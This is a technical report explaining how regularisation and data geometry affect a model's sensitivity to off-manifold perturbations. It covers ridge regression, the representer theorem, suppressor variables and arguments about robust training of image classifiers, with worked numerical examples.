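# Off-manifold robustness: how regularisation and data geometry shape a model's sensitivity to perturbations

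## Data subspaces, data manifolds and how sensitivity is measured

A machine-learning model has off-manifold robustness when changes that push an input away from the region where the data lie account for only a small share of the model's response to random noise. Robustness more generally concerns how far a small change in an input can move a model's output. Training data usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, yet a model returns an output everywhere in that space. The shape of the data and regularisation both influence those outputs. Regularisation is any addition to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data about as well.

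A model receives an image as a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey image and several per pixel for a colour image. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space, and the number of coordinates is called the ambient dimension. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, so its ambient dimension is 784. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so its ambient dimension is 3,072. Most points in these spaces look like television static, and only a tiny fraction are recognisable images.

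### The data subspace

The simplest description treats that corner as flat. The set of all weighted sums of the training inputs is their span, the smallest linear subspace that contains them all. This report calls it the data subspace, P. Two directions are orthogonal when they are at right angles, meaning their dot product is zero. The directions orthogonal to everything in P form a second subspace, P⊥.

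Any vector splits in exactly one way into a part in P and a part in P⊥. Orthogonal projection onto P keeps the first part and drops the second. For example, if the training inputs have three coordinates and the third is always zero, P is the plane of the first two (provided the inputs do not all fall on one line) and P⊥ is the third axis. The vector (3, 1, 4) then splits into (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 4). The squared lengths of the parts add up to the squared length of the whole, here 10 + 16 = 26. The "shares" discussed below use this sum.

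Principal component analysis is the usual way to measure how close data lie to a low-dimensional linear subspace. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the orthogonal direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. In MNIST, 86 components hold 90% of the variance and 153 hold 95%. In CIFAR-10, the counts are 98 and 216. So 90% of the variance lies in about 11% of the available directions in MNIST and about 3% in CIFAR-10.

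These figures show only that the data lie near a small subspace. The last 5% or 10% of the variance is spread thinly over hundreds or thousands of further directions, so the CIFAR-10 images may well span most of the space. Theorems that assume the data lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace P therefore describe an idealised dataset. Melamed and colleagues created such a dataset for an experiment on MNIST by projecting the images onto 32 principal components.

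### Data manifolds and intrinsic dimension

A flat subspace is also too crude a description of the data. When a handwritten 7 is rotated a few degrees at a time, for example, its image traces a curved path through pixel space. A manifold is a shape, possibly curved, that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. The data manifold is the low-dimensional surface near which the data lie, and a data subspace is a flat data manifold.

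The tangent space at a point on a manifold is the flat space that best approximates the manifold near that point. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the set of directions in which a small step from the point ends close to the manifold. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) describes the tangent space at a point on a sphere as the plane that touches the sphere there, perpendicular to the radius. The tangent space is the same everywhere on a flat manifold but changes orientation from point to point on a curved one, which causes most of the difficulty in extending linear results.

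The intrinsic dimension is the dimension of the tangent space, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a given point. The dimension gap is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension can be far smaller than the dimension of the data's span. For example, a circle has intrinsic dimension one but spans a plane, and a curve, which also has intrinsic dimension one, can span any number of dimensions if it winds enough.

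Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of common image collections from distances between neighbouring images. This works because the number of neighbours within a given radius grows faster with the radius when the data have more directions to spread into. Their estimates range from 7 to 13 for MNIST, from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours are used, and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image. To check the method, they generated pictures of dogs with a network that had only ten free input numbers, and the estimates settled around ten.

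The exact estimates of intrinsic dimension deserve little trust because they vary with the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to the MNIST images of the digit 1, whose dimension is commonly believed to be 8 to 11. Seven methods gave values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) found that methods can even disagree about which dataset has the lower dimension. A local form of principal component analysis gave 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10, while two neighbour-based methods gave 13 to 15 for MNIST and 28 to 32 for CIFAR-10. The data also need not lie on a single manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) estimated the dimension of each class separately and found a wide range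 within five of six image datasets, which fits a collection of separate surfaces better than a single one. Despite these disagreements, every estimate is a small fraction of the ambient dimension.

Any small change to an input can be split into a part along the tangent space and a part orthogonal to it. The part along the tangent space is an on-manifold perturbation, which turns one plausible image into another, such as a 7 into a slightly more slanted 7. The orthogonal part is an off-manifold perturbation. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) give an example in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. In EMNIST, an extension of MNIST with letters, certain background pixels have the same value in every image, so changing one of them moves the image off the manifold. Such a change should not alter a model's answer because, as Melamed and colleagues observe for flat data, it brings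 the input no closer to examples of any other class.

Random noise is almost entirely off-manifold. If the tangent space has k dimensions and the ambient space has d, a random vector has on average a fraction k/d of its squared length in the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues use a version of MNIST with k = 10 and d = 1,024, so about 99% of the squared length of random noise is off-manifold.

### Gradients, adversarial perturbations and penalties

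The input gradient of a model f at a point x is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each input coordinate. It points in the direction in which a small step raises the output fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results, the input gradient is the weight vector w at every x.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model answer wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found hardly perceptible perturbations for image classifiers by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that such changes are worst cases, unlike random noise. If the model is roughly linear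 near the input, a worst-case step confined to ℓ orthogonal directions moves the output about √ℓ times as far as a typical random step of the same length. With 3,000 such directions the factor is about 55, so a model can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

Ridge regression fits a linear model by least squares plus a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − λ, a number slightly below one, at each training step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, restate the well-known fact that under plain gradient descent weight decay takes the same steps as a squared-length (L2) penalty of suitable strength. They prove that this equivalence fails for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step by the size of its past gradients.

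### Two measures of off-manifold sensitivity

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give two ways to say how much of a model's sensitivity points off the manifold. One of them uses noise. Draw a random vector u, add it to the input, and average the squared change in the output. Then do the same with only the off-manifold part of the noise, u_off. The ratio is the off-manifold share of the response:

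average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ÷ average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

The other measure needs no noise. Split the input gradient g into a part along the tangent space and a part g_off orthogonal to it, and take the off-manifold share of the squared length:

‖g_off‖² ÷ ‖g‖²

A share of zero in this second sense means that the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two shares coincide for Gaussian noise as the noise shrinks to zero. For a small step u, the change in the output is very nearly the dot product g·u, by a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as linear near x. Suppose the noise has independent coordinates with mean zero and variance σ². When g·u is squared, each term gᵢ²uᵢ² averages to gᵢ²σ² and the cross terms average to zero, so the mean squared response is σ²‖g‖². With off-manifold noise alone, only g_off contributes to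 the dot product, and the same calculation gives σ²‖g_off‖². The ratio of the second response to the first is ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², because σ² cancels.

A linear model has weights (2, 0, 1), and its data lie in the plane of the first two coordinates. Its gradient is (2, 0, 1) everywhere, with squared length 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. The off-manifold part of the gradient is (0, 0, 1), with squared length 1, so the off-manifold share of the squared length is 1/5. Measuring with noise gives the same share. Independent zero-mean noise u with variance σ² in each coordinate changes the output by 2u₁ + u₃, which has mean square 5σ². Off-manifold noise changes only the third coordinate, so the mean square is σ², which is again 1/5 of the total. Because the model is linear, this holds for noise of any size.

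For a network and larger noise, the gradient share and noise share can disagree for two separate reasons. One is that the model may be nonlinear. For example, with the same flat data, f(x) = x₁ + x₃² has gradient (1, 0, 0) at the origin, so its gradient share is zero. Its response to off-manifold noise is u₃², with mean square 3σ⁴, so the noise share is 3σ²/(1 + 3σ²). This is about 3% for σ = 0.1 and 75% for σ = 1, so a gradient measured on the data can miss sensitivity that begins a short distance away.

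The manifold may also be curved. If the data lie on a circle of radius one centred at the origin, the off-manifold direction at (1, 0) is along the radius, and a step of length 2 inwards ends at (−1, 0), which is also on the circle. This large "off-manifold" perturbation moves one data point to another, so a model may be right to respond to it. Srinivas and colleagues note that the flatter the manifold, the more noise one can add before this happens. They expect, but do not prove, that image manifolds are smooth enough for the measure to remain meaningful at realistic noise levels.

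The off-manifold share is a relative measure, so multiplying all the weights by ten leaves it unchanged, even though the model becomes ten times as sensitive in every direction. Melamed and colleagues bound the length of the off-manifold gradient, so one of their theorems and a measured share can seem to disagree about the same network even when both are correct. A share should also be compared with that of a gradient pointing in a random direction, which is (d − k)/d, or 99% in the example of Bordt and colleagues. Bordt and colleagues report the length of the gradient's tangent part divided by the length of the whole gradient, so one minus the square of their figure gives the share used here.

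Srinivas and colleagues estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each CIFAR-10 image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. Their dimension is about five times the highest estimate of Pope and colleagues for the same dataset, so some of the directions they count as on-manifold may actually be off-manifold. They then measure how much the output changes under on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of equal length. This compares sensitivity per direction, whereas the off-manifold share adds up sensitivity over directions, and there are 23 times as many directions off the estimated manifold as on it. A network equally sensitive to both kinds of perturbation at equal length would therefore have an off-manifold share of about 96%.

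### What the training data leave open

Replacing the last weight in the linear example with an arbitrary number c gives models with weights (2, 0, c). These models all make the same predictions on every training input, since the third coordinate of each input is zero. They therefore have the same training error, and the same test error if the test data come from the same plane. Their off-manifold share is c²/(4 + c²), which can be anything from zero to just below one, and no amount of data from the plane will narrow that range.

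The same holds for curved data and for networks. Srinivas and colleagues point out that even the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible given perfect knowledge of how the data arise, is undefined off the manifold, because every class has probability zero there. Haldar and colleagues describe a trained network's decision boundary outside the data as merely an extrapolation. A network's accuracy reveals little about this extrapolation. When Pope and colleagues enlarged synthetic images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, adding ambient dimensions but no new content, the number of examples a network needed hardly changed.

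Training data do not determine a model's behaviour off the manifold, so that behaviour depends on the starting weights, the penalty, the training algorithm and the form of the model. In a linear model, a ridge penalty removes any weight component orthogonal to the data subspace, because that component adds to the penalty without improving any prediction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that neural networks become similarly insensitive off the manifold when training penalises or counters sensitivity to input changes. Melamed and colleagues prove that standard training leaves two-layer networks with large gradients orthogonal to the data subspace, which makes them vulnerable to small perturbations in those directions. Stutz and colleagues also find adversarial examples on the manifold, which would remain even if a network were insensitive to every off-manifold direction.

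## Why ridge regression and weight decay make a linear model ignore directions outside its data

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the training data do not determine the component of w in P⊥. A ridge penalty of any positive strength makes this component exactly zero.

### Splitting the weights

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, so that Xw is the list of the model's predictions, and let y be the list of targets. Ridge regression minimises

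½‖Xw − y‖² + ½λ‖w‖²

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Write w = w_P + w_⊥, with the first part in P and the second in P⊥. For any training input xᵢ, the dot product w_⊥·xᵢ is zero, because xᵢ lies in P. The prediction for xᵢ is therefore w_P·xᵢ, whatever w_⊥ is. The penalty does depend on w_⊥, since ‖w‖² = ‖w_P‖² + ‖w_⊥‖². Replacing w_⊥ with zero leaves the error as it was and lowers the penalty term by ½λ‖w_⊥‖², so a weight vector with a non-zero w_⊥ cannot be the minimiser.

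If u is any perturbation in P⊥, then w·u = 0, so f(x + u) = w·x + w·u = f(x). An adversary restricted to P⊥ therefore cannot change the model's output, however large the perturbation, and the off-manifold share of the model's sensitivity is zero.

The same argument works for any error that depends on w only through the predictions on the training inputs, not just squared error. In *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001) prove that with any such error, and any penalty that strictly increases with the length of the weight vector, every minimiser is a weighted sum of the training inputs. This is the representer theorem, which they credit in its original squared-error form to Kimeldorf and Wahba. It covers ridge regression and logistic regression with a ridge penalty, and it extends to kernel models, which are linear in a transformed version of the inputs. If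 the penalty is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing, some minimiser still lies in the span of the training inputs, but others may not. With λ = 0, adding any vector from P⊥ to a minimiser gives another minimiser.

Srinivas and colleagues use this theorem as one of two arguments that robust training makes networks insensitive to perturbations off the manifold. One of the robust training methods they study penalises the squared length of the input gradient. For a linear model, that gradient is w, so the penalty is a ridge penalty.

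### The closed form

Calculus gives the same result along with a formula. At the minimum the derivative of the ridge objective with respect to w is zero:

Xᵀ(Xw − y) + λw = 0

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows turned into columns, so multiplying Xᵀ by a list of numbers gives a weighted sum of the training inputs. Rearranging gives w = Xᵀa, with a = (y − Xw)/λ. The weight vector is a sum of training inputs, and each input's coefficient is its residual (the target minus the prediction) divided by λ. Substituting w = Xᵀa into the definition of a gives (XXᵀ + λI)a = y, where I is the identity matrix, and so

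w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

The inverse always exists, because XXᵀ has no negative eigenvalues and adding λI raises each of them by λ.

As an example, take the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), with targets 1 and 2, and set λ = 1. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot products between inputs, so it has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding λI turns the diagonal into 2 and 5, and the coefficients are 1/2 and 2/5. The weight vector is

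w = 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 2, 0) = (0.5, 0.8, 0)

Without the penalty, every vector (1, 1, c) fits both targets perfectly. The penalty makes the training predictions less accurate, at 0.5 and 1.6, and forces the third weight to zero.

### What happens during training

The closed form describes the minimiser, but people usually train models in small steps from some starting point. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, worked out what happens to a linear model on the way. In continuous time, gradient descent on the ridge objective moves the weights at the rate

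dw/dt = −Xᵀ(Xw − y) − λw

The first term is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has no component in P⊥. The orthogonal part of the weights therefore follows dw_⊥/dt = −λw_⊥, whose solution is w_⊥(t) = e^(−λt) w_⊥(0). With weight decay, w_⊥ shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends only on λ, while without it (λ = 0), w_⊥ keeps its initial value.

In the example, suppose the weights start at (0, 0, 1) and each step has size 0.1. Without decay, the first two weights approach 1 and the third stays at 1, because every training input is zero in the third coordinate. A third of the trained model's squared gradient norm then lies outside the data subspace. With λ = 1, each step multiplies the third weight by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. After 50 steps it is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, while the first two weights have settled at 0.5 and 0.8. The third weight converges most slowly because only the decay changes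 it, while the gradient of the data-fitting loss also changes the other two. Each step closes 10% of the third weight's remaining distance to its final value, compared with 20% for the first and 50% for the second.

Even without a penalty, gradient descent that starts from zero keeps the weights in the span of the training inputs, because each step adds a weighted sum of those inputs. The same is true of stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few inputs at a time, but not of adaptive optimisers such as Adam. If some weight vector fits the data perfectly, gradient descent from zero converges, for small enough steps, to the shortest one that does, since every other solution equals this one plus a vector in P⊥, which adds length. Krogh and Hertz show that infinitesimal weight decay leads to the same solution from any starting point.

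They wanted to remove w_⊥ to reduce test error rather than to improve robustness. They assumed that inputs vary in every direction but that there are too few training examples to span the space, so new inputs have components in P⊥ and leftover weights there add to the test error. Setting these weights to zero is the best guess on average when the data contain no information about them. They also found that noise in the targets affects only the weights in P. The best λ for those weights is the variance of the noise divided by the average squared size of the true weights, whereas any positive λ gives the same end result for the weights in P⊥.

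Krogh and Hertz also tested weight decay on a network with about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words. A decay of 0.00008 clearly reduced the squared error on 1,000 new words, and reduced the share of wrong phonemes by less. This suggests that weight decay helps a network generalise, but it is weak evidence about off-manifold robustness. Removing a component of a linear model's weights also removes it from the input gradient, but in a network the data leave some combinations of weights undetermined, and shrinking these need not make the output less sensitive to any particular change in the input.

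### When the result fails

The penalty must use the Euclidean length of the weights to guarantee a solution in the span of the data. *When is there a representer theorem?* (Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil, 2008) shows that a penalty gives this guarantee for every dataset if and only if adding a vector orthogonal to the weights never lowers the penalty. In two or more dimensions, the only differentiable penalties that meet this condition are non-decreasing functions of the Euclidean length. The L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, is often used to make many weights zero. It is not differentiable, so the previous result doesn't cover it, but *Characterizing the Representer Theorem* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2013) proves that the only norms that give the guarantee are multiples of the Euclidean norm.

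An L1 penalty can leave a linear model sensitive to directions outside its data, even with a single training input. If the input is (2, 1) and the target is 1, P is the line through (2, 1) and P⊥ is the line through (1, −2). The only weight vector in P that fits the target is (0.4, 0.2). Adding (0.1, −0.2), which is in P⊥, gives (0.5, 0), which fits just as well. The Euclidean length rises from about 0.45 to 0.5, but the sum of absolute values falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so a weak L1 penalty picks a solution close to (0.5, 0). If the input then moves by (1, −2) to (3, −1), the weights (0.4, 0.2) still give a prediction of 1, while (0.5, 0) gives 1.5. This problem doesn't occur in the earlier three-coordinate example, because P lines up with the axes and dropping the third weight lowers the L1 penalty too. It occurs when P is tilted relative to the axes, as it normally is for images.

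Rescaling the inputs can break the result in the same way. Analysts often standardise each coordinate to unit variance before ridge regression, which amounts to penalising some of the original weights more than others. Halving the first coordinate of (2, 1) gives the input (1, 1), and a very weak ridge penalty then gives weights of about (0.5, 0.5). In the original coordinates these weights are (0.25, 0.5), and moving the input by (1, −2) changes the prediction from 1 to 0.25. The model ignores directions orthogonal to the rescaled data, which generally differ from those orthogonal to the original data.

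The penalty must also pull the weights towards zero. Schölkopf and colleagues instead consider a penalty on the distance from some fixed model, and find that the solution contains a multiple of that model. In the linear case, a penalty on ‖w − w₀‖² makes w_⊥ equal to the orthogonal part of w₀. Penalising changes to an existing model's weights during an update therefore preserves its sensitivity to directions outside the data subspace.

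The theorem also requires the data to lie exactly in a proper subspace. If the training inputs span the whole space, P⊥ contains only the zero vector and the theorem holds trivially. A little independent noise in every pixel is enough to make the inputs span the whole space once there are at least as many images as pixel values per image. Ridge regression still shrinks the weights in directions where the data vary only slightly, but it no longer sets them to zero.

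The opposite problem arises with few examples, because the theorem concerns the span of the training inputs, which can be smaller than the span of the data the model is later used on. A thousand CIFAR-10 images span at most 1,000 of the 3,072 dimensions, so a ridge model trained on them ignores at least 2,072 directions, even though new photographs probably vary along many of them. The model ignores these directions partly because the training set was too small to reveal the information in them.

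### The intercept

Most linear models include an intercept b, so that f(x) = w·x + b. The splitting argument works for any fixed b, so w still lies in the span of the inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues state a version of the theorem that allows for such unpenalised terms. But the span can contain a direction in which the data never vary. For example, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) span the whole plane, even though their second coordinate is constant. If their targets are 3 and 1, ridge regression with λ = 1 and no intercept gives w = (2/3, 4/3). The second weight is large because the constant coordinate acts as the missing intercept.

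Adding an unpenalised intercept b fixes this. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, so the residuals sum to zero. The weight vector w is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its residual and divided by λ. Because the residuals sum to zero, subtracting the mean input x̄ from every input in this sum leaves w unchanged. The weights therefore lie in the span of the centred inputs xᵢ − x̄, which contains only directions in which the data vary. In the example, the solution becomes w = (2/3, 0) with b = 2. For squared error, centring the inputs and targets before fitting has the same effect.

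If the penalty also covers the intercept, it only partly removes this sensitivity. With λ = 1, the example gives w = (2/3, 0.8) and b = 0.8, because splitting the constant between the second weight and the intercept makes the sum of their squares smaller. Applying weight decay to every parameter, as is common, can therefore leave a linear model sensitive to a coordinate that never varies in its training data.

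### Coordinates that are uncorrelated with the label

Srinivas and colleagues also claim that if a coordinate xᵢ varies in the data but is uncorrelated with the label, a linear model's mean squared error is lowest only when the weight wᵢ is 0. They infer this from the fact that wᵢxᵢ is uncorrelated with the label too. If this were right, a linear model would ignore distractors (the parts of an input that vary independently of the label) as well as directions in which the data don't vary.

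The claim is false in general, because the best linear model can give weight to an input that is independent of the label. Let s and n be independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The label is s, and the model receives two inputs, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n. The second input is independent of the label, but the only weights that predict the label perfectly are (1, −1), which give (s + n) − n = s. If the second weight has to be zero, the best first weight is 1/2 and the mean squared error is 1/2. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. It is useless on its own, but it lets the model subtract the noise from x₁.

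The gap in the argument shows up when one expands the mean squared error and collects the terms that contain w₂:

w₂² × mean of x₂² + 2w₁w₂ × mean of x₁x₂ − 2w₂ × mean of x₂s

Zero correlation with the label removes only the last term. The middle term remains whenever x₂ is correlated with x₁. Here, with w₁ = 1, the three terms add up to w₂² + 2w₂, which is lowest at w₂ = −1. The claim does hold for a coordinate that is uncorrelated with the label and with all the other coordinates.

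A ridge penalty does not rescue the claim. Minimising half the mean squared error plus ½λ‖w‖² gives

w₁ = (1 + λ)/(1 + 3λ + λ²) and w₂ = −1/(1 + 3λ + λ²)

so the second weight is non-zero for every finite λ.

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | −0.76 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.84 |

As λ grows, the second weight shrinks faster than the first, since the ratio of the second to the first is −1/(1 + λ). But when λ is large enough to make the second weight much smaller than the first, the model predicts hardly better than one that always outputs zero, which has an error of 1. This is consistent with the span theorem because the two inputs vary in every direction of the plane. P⊥ therefore contains only the zero vector, and sensitivity to x₂ is sensitivity within the data subspace.

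*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the same example to warn brain researchers against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal is. In its version, one recording channel picks up a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance. The paper also constructs a two-channel case in which the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. The two classes differ only in their average on channel 1, but the noise in the channels is correlated, and the optimal classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Using both channels raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the label to 0.92, from 0.83 with channel 1 alone.

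Haufe and colleagues tested whether regularisation helps by simulating 100 datasets with 64 channels in a square grid. The signal was present in the upper and lower left corners, and a stronger distractor in the upper left and upper right. They fitted logistic regression with no penalty, an L1 penalty and a squared-length penalty, choosing the penalty strengths by cross-validation. All three versions put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal, consistently across datasets. The squared-length penalty brought the weights closer to the true layout of the signal, with a correlation of 0.76 against 0.44 without a penalty. This fits the table, where a stronger penalty reduces the suppressor's relative weight without removing it.

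Haufe and colleagues recommend multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data to find which inputs carry the signal. In the two-input example, this matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and it turns the weights (1, −1) into (1, 0), correctly showing that x₂ contains no information about the label. However, the method's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts. Applied to the ridge weights for λ = 1, it gives (0.6, 0.2), because the penalised model's output still contains some of the noise n, which is correlated with x₂.

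## The case that trained networks learn to ignore off-manifold directions

A ridge penalty makes a linear model ignore every direction orthogonal to its data. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training has much the same effect on neural networks, even when the data manifold is curved. They also argue that the best possible classifier would ignore off-manifold directions. Their evidence that training a network leads to such a classifier comes from experiments with images, not from a proof. Proofs about training itself exist for simpler networks, in settings where the label depends on only a few directions of the input.

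### Why fitting the data protects only on-manifold sensitivity

One robust training method penalises the squared length of the input gradient. Training then minimises the average, over the training inputs, of

loss(f(x), y) + λ‖∇f(x)‖²

The loss here is cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. The penalty on its own treats all directions alike. But at each training input it splits into an on-manifold and an off-manifold term:

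‖∇f(x)‖² = ‖∇f_on(x)‖² + ‖∇f_off(x)‖²

A classifier that separates cats from dogs must change its output somewhere on the manifold between them, so it needs some on-manifold gradient. Reducing this gradient lowers the penalty but worsens the fit, whereas removing the off-manifold gradient lowers the penalty without affecting predictions on the data. As λ increases, off-manifold sensitivity should therefore fall easily, while on-manifold sensitivity should fall only if training loss rises and accuracy on new images drops.

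The same reasoning worked for ridge regression, where w_P and w_⊥ are separate quantities and training can shrink one without changing the other. In a network the same weights affect both parts of the gradient, so Srinivas and colleagues have to assume that the model can adjust the two parts independently. Whether it can depends on the model's flexibility. Suppose the data lie on the unit circle and the target is the height x₂. The linear model f(x) = x₂ fits perfectly, but at the top of the circle its gradient points straight outwards, off the manifold. No linear model can remove that gradient without spoiling its predictions elsewhere on the circle. The function x₂/‖x‖ has the same values on the circle, and its gradient is tangent to the circle at every point. A large network can approximate this function, but the argument does not establish that training will find it.

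The argument carries over, at least roughly, to the other robust training methods that Srinivas and colleagues study. Their smoothness penalty is the average squared change in the output under Gaussian noise, which is about σ²‖∇f(x)‖² when the noise variance σ² is small. Training on noisy copies of the images, which they call randomised smoothing, approaches a gradient penalty as the number of copies grows. Adversarial training replaces each image with the most damaging perturbed version within distance ε. To first order, this raises the loss by ε times the length of the loss's gradient, and any off-manifold component adds to that length.

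### Weight decay and gradient penalties in a network

For a linear model, a gradient penalty is the same as a ridge penalty on the weights. The two come apart in even the simplest neural network. A two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ[wₖ·x + bₖ]₊

where [t]₊ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each term in the sum is a neuron, with inner weights wₖ, a bias bₖ and an outer weight aₖ. The input gradient at x is the sum of aₖwₖ over the neurons that are active there, meaning those whose bracket is positive. A gradient penalty therefore depends on the active neurons at the training inputs, and on how their contributions add up or cancel. Weight decay shrinks the weights of every neuron, active or not.

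For example, suppose that the third coordinate is zero in all the data and that the network contains the neuron [x₃ − 1]₊. This neuron is inactive at every training input, so a gradient penalty has no effect on it, but moving an input to x₃ = 3 switches it on and changes the output by 2. Weight decay would shrink this neuron. A gradient penalty can guarantee robustness only in the immediate neighbourhood of the data, and training with noise or adversarial perturbations extends that neighbourhood to roughly the size of the perturbations.

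On curved data, weight decay cannot target off-manifold sensitivity alone. On the unit circle, the weight vector (0, 1) is tangent to the manifold at (1, 0) and orthogonal to it at (0, 1). Weight decay shrinks the whole vector, so it reduces on-manifold sensitivity at the first point and off-manifold sensitivity at the second. A gradient penalty applies separately at each training input, where the local tangent space determines which parts of the gradient are on-manifold and off-manifold. Each inner weight vector has a fixed off-manifold part, the one in P⊥, only when the data is flat, and weight decay can then shrink that part without affecting the fit. Srinivas and colleagues varied the strength of robust training, so their results are not evidence that ordinary weight decay has the same effect.

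### Signal, distractor and the best possible classifier

A classifier should ignore some changes along the data manifold. In bird photographs, for example, the background varies but ideally carries no information about the species. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of the input the signal and the rest the distractor. Formally, the signal is the part of an image kept by the mask that retains the fewest pixels, provided the masked-out pixels are statistically independent of the label. The signal manifold is the surface along which the signal varies.

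Some tasks have no distractor. In MNIST the background is always black, so the digit is the entire signal. A dataset with many diverse classes may also have no distractor, because the background helps predict the label. For example, if some classes are photographs of deep space, a black background is strong evidence about the label. In these cases the signal manifold and the data manifold are the same.

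Srinivas and colleagues then prove a theorem about the Bayes optimal classifier, the best one possible: its input gradient lies on the signal manifold. With equally common classes, the classifier's probability for class i is p(x | i) divided by the sum of p(x | j) over all classes j. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

The right-hand side contains only gradients of the class densities, so if all of these are tangent to the data manifold, the classifier's gradient is tangent too. If the distractor component is the same vector d for every class, it contributes d − Σⱼ p(j | x)d. This is zero because the probabilities p(j | x) sum to one, which leaves only the signal component.

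The gradients in this formula exist only if each class has a density around x in every direction, and data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold have no such density. Srinivas and colleagues therefore assume a perturbed data distribution that extends beyond the manifold. They take it from a denoising autoencoder with random output, or equivalently from a generative model trained to remove noise from images.

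The theorem's conclusion about off-manifold directions depends on the noise being independent of the label. This is a natural assumption, since a camera's sensor noise, for example, is unrelated to what is in the picture. Suppose the data lie in a plane and every input receives Gaussian noise of variance σ² in the third coordinate. The log density of each class then contains the term −x₃²/(2σ²), which is the same for all classes, so it cancels and the best classifier ignores x₃. If instead the noise has mean +m for one class and −m for the other, the log odds of the two classes gain the term 2mx₃/σ². The two classifiers agree everywhere on the plane, where x₃ = 0, but the second is sensitive to x₃ at every point.

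The proof also assumes that the class gradients are tangent to one common data manifold, which fails if each class has its own surface. If one class fills the line x₂ = 0 and the other the line x₂ = 1, the tangent direction is x₁ for both, but the label depends entirely on x₂. With equal Gaussian noise around both lines, the gradient of the log odds is (0, 1/σ²), which is entirely off-manifold. The theorem suits data in which a path along the manifold leads from one class to another. Estimates of intrinsic dimension differ widely between the classes of common image datasets, which suggests that such a path does not always exist.

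The proof has another gap, because it works only if the distractor component of ∇ log p(x | i) is the same for every class, while the definition requires only that the distractor by itself is independent of the label. The suppressor variable from the linear case meets the definition but not the proof's condition. Let the label be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let s be Gaussian with mean equal to the label and variance v, and let n be independent noise. The inputs are x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n. By the definition, x₂ is the distractor, since it is independent of the label and x₁ is not. But the best classifier recovers s as x₁ − x₂, and its log odds are 2(x₁ − x₂)/v, so half of the gradient's squared length lies on the distractor.

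Similarly, the background of a photograph may carry no information about whether an animal is a cat or a dog but still show how the scene is lit, which helps in judging the colour of the fur. The theorem holds if the distractor is independent of the label and the signal taken together.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer image classifiers (ResNet18) on CIFAR-10. They used all four robust training methods, each at many strengths, and reported averages and ranges over ten random seeds. They measured sensitivity to on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of equal length, using the tangent spaces estimated by their autoencoder.

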